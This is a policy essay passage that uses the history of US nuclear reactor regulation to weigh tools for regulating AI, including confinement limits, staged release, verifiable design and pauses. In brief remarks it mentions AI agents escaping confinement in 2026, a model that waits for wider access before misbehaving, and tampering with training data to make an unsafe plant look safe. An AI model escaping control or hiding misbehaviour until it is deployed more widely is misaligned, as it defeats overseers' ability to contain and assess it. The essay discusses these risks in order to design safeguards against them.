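Bye is more open to AI in routine control. He describes a learned controller that kept the liquid in a chemical plant's tank at the right level when a conventional controller could not. A nuclear plant might accept such a device if its inputs and outputs were confined and a conventional safety system backed it up. The claim that the plant is safe would then rest on the conventional system. The NRC adopted much the same solution for software in 1993.

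### Using AI to write license applications

Several companies want to use AI for nuclear paperwork. Microsoft has promoted its AI for drafting nuclear license applications, Westinghouse has trained a model on its own nuclear data to support licensing, and the start-up Atomic Canyon is working with two national laboratories. These models don't control reactors, but an error in a safety analysis can end up in the plant's design.

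Guerra and Khlaaf (2025), in *Fission for Algorithms*, object that such projects rest on a misunderstanding of what licensing is for. An applicant writes a safety analysis so that the people responsible for a plant work out what could go wrong and how to control it. If a model drafts the analysis, the company may have the document without having learned these things. Guerra and Khlaaf also expect mistakes to be hard to catch, because a model can write text that looks compliant but omits a hazard or gets a dose limit wrong, and reviewers tend to trust computer output. Careful checking might take longer than writing the document by hand.

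On accuracy, they cite a test in which GPT-4o answered fewer than half of a set of factual questions correctly, and an early 2025 study in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers by 19 percent. Current models are much more capable, so these results are weak evidence of how often one would get a safety analysis wrong today.

The objection about understanding is the more persuasive one, and it applies even to a perfect report, which would not prepare a plant's engineers for an accident they had never thought through. But people can produce hollow paperwork without AI, as the contractors who wrote the Nimrod aircraft's safety case did. The objection is also weaker against a tool that finds old documents or checks engineers' own analysis for contradictions.

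Guerra and Khlaaf also worry about security. Someone could tamper with a model or its training data so that it makes an unsafe plant look safe, and giving a commercial model access to sensitive designs could help a country build nuclear weapons. Better models would not remove either danger. The 18-month limit on American reviews of new reactors makes careful checking more important, because NRC staff will have less time to find what the applicant missed.

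### When the learned system is the whole product

Nuclear regulators mostly handled software by restricting its role and backing it up with a different kind of system. This worked because a reactor's backup can be much simpler than the system it backs up. Running a reactor efficiently takes thousands of adjustments, but a device that measures pressure and drops the control rods can stop the chain reaction regardless of why the pressure rose.

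Some AI products allow the same approach. Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its bills, and its bank limits the agent to $1,000 a day. As long as the agent can't change the limit, the company can't lose more than $1,000 a day this way, however badly the model behaves. Nobody needs to know the model's failure rate, just as the NRC's analysts did not need one for the valve.

Other products have no equivalent of a pressure gauge. If a chatbot explains how to make a pathogen more infectious, the danger lies in the meaning of the text, and detecting it requires knowledge of biology. A filter that can do this will probably be another learned model, which brings back the problem of nameplate diversity. There are different kinds of barriers at later stages. For example, companies that make DNA to order can screen their orders. But the AI developer doesn't control those barriers, and they cover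 only some of the harms that a general-purpose model could contribute to.

A backup also has to suit the type of failure. NRC guidance distinguishes software that fails to act when needed from software that acts when it should not. Much of the NRC's policy on backups concerns failures to act, such as a pump that never starts. With AI agents, the greater worry is often an unwanted action, such as deleting a database. A standby system does not prevent such actions, so the agent needs limits on what it can do.

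In a nuclear plant, the owner decides what a model may control and designs the equipment around it. A general-purpose developer sells the same model to thousands of customers and can't do this for each of them, but the hospital, bank or utility that connects the model to its own systems often can. Its regulator could adapt the NRC's question and ask what would happen if the model produced the worst possible output. This approach wouldn't cover people who use a chatbot or an open-weight model to plan an attack, because no responsible company has designed anything around the model in those cases.

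A developer's use of its own models is a more promising case. Much like a plant owner, a developer that lets agents write code and run experiments owns the computers, sets the permissions and can install simple limits that the agents cannot change. The escapes of 2026 show that developers have not always confined their agents well, but a regulator could require them to assume that the model will try to escape and to show that the limits would hold.

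This approach has drawbacks that are more serious for AI than for nuclear plants. If software was too hard to justify, a plant owner could keep the analog equipment, which did the same job. Customers buy a general-purpose model largely for work that no simpler machine can do, so a simple backup can stop the model but can't replace it. Cautious limits will also sometimes stop a model when nothing is wrong. A reactor owner accepts an occasional needless shutdown as a condition of holding a license, but an AI developer with no license to protect may lose customers to a rival with looser limits.

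## Whether the conditions came before regulation or were created by it

Power reactors met few of the seven conditions when the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) began licensing them in the 1950s. Regulators used crude substitutes for what they did not know, and over about 25 years they and the industry built much of what was missing. So the tools may still work for AI even if it lacks these conditions today.

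### Licensing with little experience

Congress gave the government a near monopoly on nuclear technology in 1946. In 1954 it let private companies build reactors and told the AEC both to promote the new industry and to protect the public from it. Walker and Wellock (2010) report in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* that the regulators did not know how radiation would change the materials in a reactor, how long steel would last under stress there, or how water would react with uranium. Nobody knew which type of reactor would turn out best, so the staff judged each application separately. In 1956 the chairman of the AEC's panel of outside experts told Congress that deciding whether a hazard was acceptably low was "a matter of competent judgment."

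That judgment was already under pressure. A group of utilities wanted to build a fast breeder, a reactor that makes more fuel than it uses, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The expert panel thought there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run there safely. Meanwhile, the AEC's chairman had told Congress that he planned to attend the groundbreaking. In August 1956 the commissioners voted three to one for a conditional permit, which left the safety questions to be settled later. One of them said that waiting for the answers "might delay a very important program." Ten years later, a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant in the reactor and some of the fuel melted, though nobody was hurt.

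The hurry came partly from international competition. In 1953 an AEC commissioner warned of a "nuclear power race" with the Soviet Union, and in 1955 another feared that the technology would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation." Reactor regulation began during a race, which weakens the argument that AI cannot be regulated like reactors because companies and countries are racing to build it.

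The oldest substitute for knowledge was distance. In 1950 an AEC safety committee used a rule of thumb for the area around a reactor in which nobody should live:

radius in miles = 0.01 × √(heat output in kilowatts)

For a modern plant that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, the radius would be 17 miles and the empty area more than 900 square miles. Few utilities could have bought that much land near their customers. Containment buildings let them build closer to cities.

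The AEC's 1962 siting rule combined distance with containment. According to NRC's *Severe Accident Regulatory Decisions*, applicants assumed that much of the core had melted and had released all its radioactive noble gases, half its iodine and 1 percent of its solids into the containment at once. If the containment leaked 0.1 percent of its air a day, about 0.05 percent of the core's iodine would escape on the first day, and the applicant could calculate the dose to someone at the site fence. Applicants did not have to work out how the core would come to melt or how often that would happen.

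This method needed neither a list of failures nor a failure rate. But it depended on the containment surviving the meltdown, which experts could no longer assume after 1966.

### WASH-740 and the missing probability

In 1957 Congress was deciding whether to insure the nuclear industry and wanted to know how bad an accident could be. The AEC responded with *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants* (WASH-740). Researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory considered a reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat, a sixth as much as a large modern one. They placed it 30 miles upwind of a major city, according to Nuclear Monitor (2007), an antinuclear newsletter. In the worst case, where both the cooling and the containment failed, they estimated 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage.

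They could not calculate how likely this was, so they asked experts. The estimates ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion a year for each large reactor, according to a passage quoted by the blogger Devanney. With 100 such reactors and 3,400 deaths per accident, that range implies between 3.4 deaths a year and one death every 2,900 years. Wellock reports that the AEC called the probability exceedingly low but admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know the exact magnitude," and the exact probability of accidents this rare is still unknown.

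Dixy Lee Ray, who later led the AEC, called the study an "albatross around our necks." In 1964 Congress's atomic energy committee asked for an update, presumably expecting better results. But reactors had grown, and larger reactors contain more radioactive material, so the worst-case estimate rose to 45,000 deaths, 100,000 injuries and $17 billion in damage, according to the Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)*.

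The AEC hoped to put these numbers in context by showing that a major accident was improbable. But there was so little operating data that a contractor could show only that such an accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of reactor operation. At that rate, 1,000 reactors would have two a year. A second method gave the absurdly optimistic estimates that the AEC had to discard, the lowest of which was about 20 trillion times smaller than the once-in-500-years figure. The AEC did not release the update until 1973, after a freedom-of-information request.

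The regulator kept licensing reactors in the meantime. NRC (1999) acknowledged that many of its rules were written before anyone had systematic estimates of risk, and were based on experience, tests and expert judgment. So regulators can run a licensing system without knowing the probability of a catastrophe.

It is much harder to show that the early system made reactors safe. American power reactors had run for only about 100 reactor-years by 1970. Even if none of them had melted fuel, the 3/n rule would exclude only accident rates above about 3 percent per reactor per year. The 1950s show that regulators could start without the conditions, but most of the evidence that their tools worked comes from later, when more of the conditions were in place.

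### Where the seven conditions came from

The laws of physics already existed, and the number of operators stayed small for economic reasons, but people created most of the other conditions. The table gives one dated step for each condition in the United States.

| Condition | Main origin | Dated step |
|---|---|---|
| Stable physics | Nature | 1971: design criteria require reactors whose own feedback counteracts a rapid rise in power |
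| Listable failure modes | Nature, then analysts | 1975: the Reactor Safety Study works backward from melted fuel |
| Measurable failure rates | Operators and regulators | 1984: a uniform rule states which events operators must report |
| Independent barriers | Engineers and regulators | 1967: draft criteria extend the single-failure rule to emergency power and cooling |
| A fixed design | Manufacturers and regulators | 1975: the NRC publishes a standard plan for reviewing applications |
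| Few, identifiable operators | Economics and law | 1954: Congress opens the industry to private companies but makes them get a license |
| Inspectable hardware | Nature and regulators | After 1979: the NRC makes resident inspectors permanent at every commercial plant |

Some of the conditions that had to be built depended on others. Engineers can pool failure data from 200 valves only if the valves are similar and somebody has recorded how each was made and maintained. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a code for nuclear vessels in 1963. In 1970, when dozens of reactors were already under construction, the AEC began to require formal quality assurance, including records of how companies made and tested important parts.

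Manufacturers were partly responsible for reactor designs becoming more alike. By the mid-1970s they had mostly settled on their own versions of two kinds of water-cooled reactor, and they had commercial reasons to sell something familiar. Early licensing may even have slowed this down, because the AEC wanted companies to try different designs. Designs also changed after regulators approved them. The Humboldt Bay plant in California started up in 1962, and by 1976, according to the NRC, regulators had required 64 safety upgrades there, 42 of them to address problems specific to its unusual design.

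Even stable physics depended partly on which designs regulators allowed. The same physical laws governed American reactors and the one at Chernobyl, but the 1971 criteria kept designs without self-limiting feedback off the American market.

There were few operators mainly because plants were expensive. But the government owned every plant until 1954, and for years afterwards it still owned the fuel and lent it to the utilities. The AEC was therefore a company's only source of fuel, which gave it leverage when it wanted information. No AI regulator starts from such a strong position, since private companies built the industry and already own the models.

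### The optimist's inference

An optimist can argue from this history that AI is now roughly where reactors were in 1957, and that regulators should therefore begin with caution and judgment and use their powers to make the technology easier to regulate. If developers had to release models more slowly, report failures and design systems that can be verified, the missing conditions might appear within a few years.

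This argument rebuts the claim that the tools cannot work for AI. It is much weaker as a prediction, because the fact that one technology became easier to regulate does not show that another will. The optimist needs to explain how each measure would produce a condition that AI lacks.

Reporting duties are the easy case, because they would supply failure rates, at least for common failures.

Slower releases would work in a similar way, with a small number of users in place of distance. Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, point out that software developers usually improve a product by releasing it regularly to users, but the two authors think more powerful AI may call for more careful control of prototypes and releases. Suppose a developer lets an agent perform 100,000 tasks for a first group of users and sees no serious failures. The 3/n rule puts the failure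 rate below 3 in 100,000, so if the next group has a million tasks, the developer should expect at most about 30 serious failures. The same limit applies to each later stage if it is ten times the size of the one before and the earlier stage had no serious failures.

Gradual release helps only with harms that society can survive more than once, because 30 leaked passwords might be tolerable but 30 catastrophes are not. The calculation also assumes that later users resemble earlier ones and that the model behaves the same way throughout. An attacker, or a model that waited for wider access before misbehaving, would make the calculation wrong.

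### Designing AI that can be verified

Touzet and colleagues want developers to change the technology itself. They argue that some harms are so severe that their probability must be zero, and that for these a regulator should require proof that a system is safe, not just a low estimate of risk. In their view, current models cannot meet this standard, because it is difficult to list the ways a general-purpose model might fail and nobody can safely stage a real loss of control to test the safeguards. They conclude that research on provably safe AI is urgent, and that interpretability research is a second route to the same goal.

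In one research program of this kind, guaranteed safe AI, developers would write a mathematical model of the part of the world that an AI system affects and a precise statement of what must never happen. A checking program would accept the system's output only if it came with a proof that, according to the model, the forbidden event could not follow.

This might work well for an AI system that schedules power stations. Engineers can write down how electricity flows through a grid and require that no line carries more current than it can bear. The learned system can be opaque, because the checker examines its schedule, not its weights. Describing the world and the harm may be a bigger obstacle than writing the proofs, now that AI systems produce groundbreaking mathematics. For example, nobody can write "never help anyone make a biological weapon" as a formula over all possible conversations.

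Verification therefore seems most promising where good physical models already exist. It would make many specialized systems easier to regulate, but not a chatbot that people can use for anything. A developer could also lose customers by replacing a general AI model with several verifiable ones, so somebody would probably have to require the change.

The demand for zero probability is also stricter than any standard reactors have met. A proof rules out an event only if its assumptions hold, and reactor engineers stopped claiming that the worst accident would be harmless once they doubted their assumption about containment.

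Touzet and colleagues also describe a less ambitious precedent, the US Navy's SUBSAFE program for submarines, which began after the *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people on board. To certify that a submarine's hull will stay watertight, the program requires evidence that someone else can check, such as measurements, test results and records of where the steel came from. It does not accept probability estimates as evidence because nobody can verify them. AI developers could keep similar records of training data, weight changes and test results without any breakthrough in mathematics. Outsiders could use these records to verify a model's history, but not how it will behave.

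### Strategies that do not use probabilities

Gutfraind and Bier start from the same problem, that nobody can list the risks of language models or put good numbers on them, and look for methods that engineers use in that situation. They draw on a catalogue of more than 100, from nuclear engineering, medicine, military science and other fields. The methods fall into five groups:

- structural: build the system to tolerate surprises, for example with safety margins, separate compartments or parts that fail first to protect the rest;
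- reactive: detect trouble early and contain it;
- formal: search for hazards with a set procedure, such as going through each part and asking how it could fail;
- adversarial: make an attacker's work harder with decoys or unpredictable checks;
- long-term: keep options open through prototypes, research and training.

Software engineers already use many of these. Gutfraind and Bier think others are rare or new in AI, including checkrides and bounding analysis. A checkride is a practical test that a pilot takes with an examiner on board. In a bounding analysis, engineers calculate the worst possible result, regardless of how likely it is. The AEC's 1962 siting rule used this method. For an AI agent, the equivalent would be to assume that it misuses every permission it has and add up the damage.

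The evidence that the catalogue helps is thin. In an earlier project, Gutfraind and a colleague searched it for ways to stop a language model from making up answers. They judged 15 percent of the strategies highly promising and new to the project, and the team had already considered or used another 31 percent. That suggests the catalogue is a good source of ideas, but the project did not involve attackers, and a count of promising ideas does not measure how many wrong answers they would prevent.

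A strategy that does without probabilities still depends on the other conditions. Gutfraind and Bier recommend putting several different filters around a model, but these help much less if the same request defeats them all. Decoys lose their value if a model recognizes them. Without probabilities, a regulator cannot easily say how many safeguards are enough. Gutfraind and Bier expect developers to move toward probabilities as data accumulates, as happened with reactors.

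### What reactors had that AI may not

The most common objection to the optimistic view is that reactor regulators had decades to develop their rules. The AEC issued its general design criteria 17 years after the 1954 act, and the NRC's standard review plan followed four years later. If an AI regulator took 17 years, the models in use when it started would have been out of use for well over a decade by the time it issued its rules.

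The difference is real but easy to exaggerate, because reactors also developed faster than their regulators could follow. Between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600 percent while its regulatory staff grew by about 50 percent, which left nearly five times as much work for each employee. The agency caught up by ordering changes to plants that companies had already started or finished. This was expensive but possible because the plants stayed where they were. A regulator could order a similar change to a model that runs on its developer's computers, but not to copies that people have downloaded.

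Reactor accidents also left time to learn from them. In January 1961, a small Army reactor in Idaho exploded when a worker pulled its central control rod too far out by hand, killing all three people there. Afterwards, designers had to ensure that a reactor would stay shut down even with its most powerful control rod stuck outside the core. The breeder accident near Detroit, the Browns Ferry fire and Three Mile Island caused no known immediate deaths among the public, and Three Mile Island led the utilities to set up their own inspection body. The AI escapes of 2026 may be similar warnings. Regulators will get more warnings if harm from AI grows gradually, but they may not get another chance if nobody can reverse a model's first serious escape. No one knows which is more likely.

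Accidents also reveal different things about reactors and AI models. After Three Mile Island, inspectors could look for the same fault in similar plants while most other reactors kept running. Every copy of an AI model has the same weights, so a dangerous flaw found in one is present in all of them. But a developer that controls the copies can replace them all in a day.

Reactor designs were also easier to analyze, although regulators and manufacturers did not choose them only for that reason. The Navy's experience with submarines made the expert panel more comfortable with water-cooled reactors than with the breeder. Drouin and colleagues report that by 1969 an AEC study group wanted the greatest emphasis on plants that would perform in a "reliable and predictable manner." AI developers mostly choose designs for capability and cost, but some of their choices affect how easily others can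 check a model, such as whether it reasons in readable text. A regulator could restrict those choices, much as the 1971 criteria restricted the kinds of feedback a reactor could have.

### What the calls to pace AI would buy

In November 2026, Amodei proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days, and OpenAI proposed shared limits on capability. In doing so, these industry leaders in effect accepted that regulators and researchers need more time.

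A ninety-day wait would allow extensive testing. An agent that performs 10 million test tasks a day would complete 900 million, and if none of them went seriously wrong, the 3/n rule would put the failure rate below one in 300 million tasks. Outside testers could also attack the safeguards and look for weaknesses that several safeguards share. But ninety days is far too short to develop a new kind of verifiable system or train a corps of inspectors. The Reactor Safety Study alone took three years, even though its engineers already understood the plants. Repeated waits would give researchers more time, but developers would be training new models between them, and some of the researchers' findings would go out of date.

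OpenAI's version fits the lessons of nuclear history better, because its chief scientist tied the limits to a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI rather than to a date. The AEC let construction of the breeder reactor near Detroit begin before it had settled the safety questions. By the time it had answers, the utilities had spent heavily and the AEC's reputation was at stake. A limit tied to a milestone avoids that pressure only if someone other than the developers decides when they have reached it.

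A pause does not by itself create any of the seven conditions. The AEC had years to test emergency cooling, but its safety research had to compete for money with more popular work on new reactors. Congress split the agency in January 1975 and gave the NRC a legally protected research office. A pause on AI would be more useful if it came with money for testing and a duty to give testers access.

### Which tools need the fewest conditions

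Reporting and record-keeping duties need the least in place beforehand. A regulator has to know who the developers are and be able to punish them for hiding failures, but it does not have to understand the model. These duties also help produce the failure-rate data and fixed descriptions that other regulatory tools use later, which is a good reason to impose them first.

Defense in depth comes next, since barriers can help even when the list of possible accidents is incomplete and the barriers are not fully independent of one another. For AI, the nearest equivalent of a containment building is to limit what a model can access, who can use it and how many copies run, on the assumption that its training has failed. These limits work only while someone keeps control of the model's weights.

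Licensing needs an identifiable applicant, a definite thing to approve and an authority that can refuse. Frontier developers could meet the first two requirements now if each license covered a particular model and a stated range of uses. The early AEC had the authority to refuse, but its duty to promote nuclear power made it reluctant to do so. The usual list of conditions omits a regulator that is free to refuse. Of all the missing conditions, this is the one a legislature can most directly supply.

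Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) needs the most information: a nearly complete list of possible failures, rates for most of the steps involved, and a good account of how those steps depend on each other. Reactor regulators worked without it for about 20 years, and an AI regulator could also start without it.
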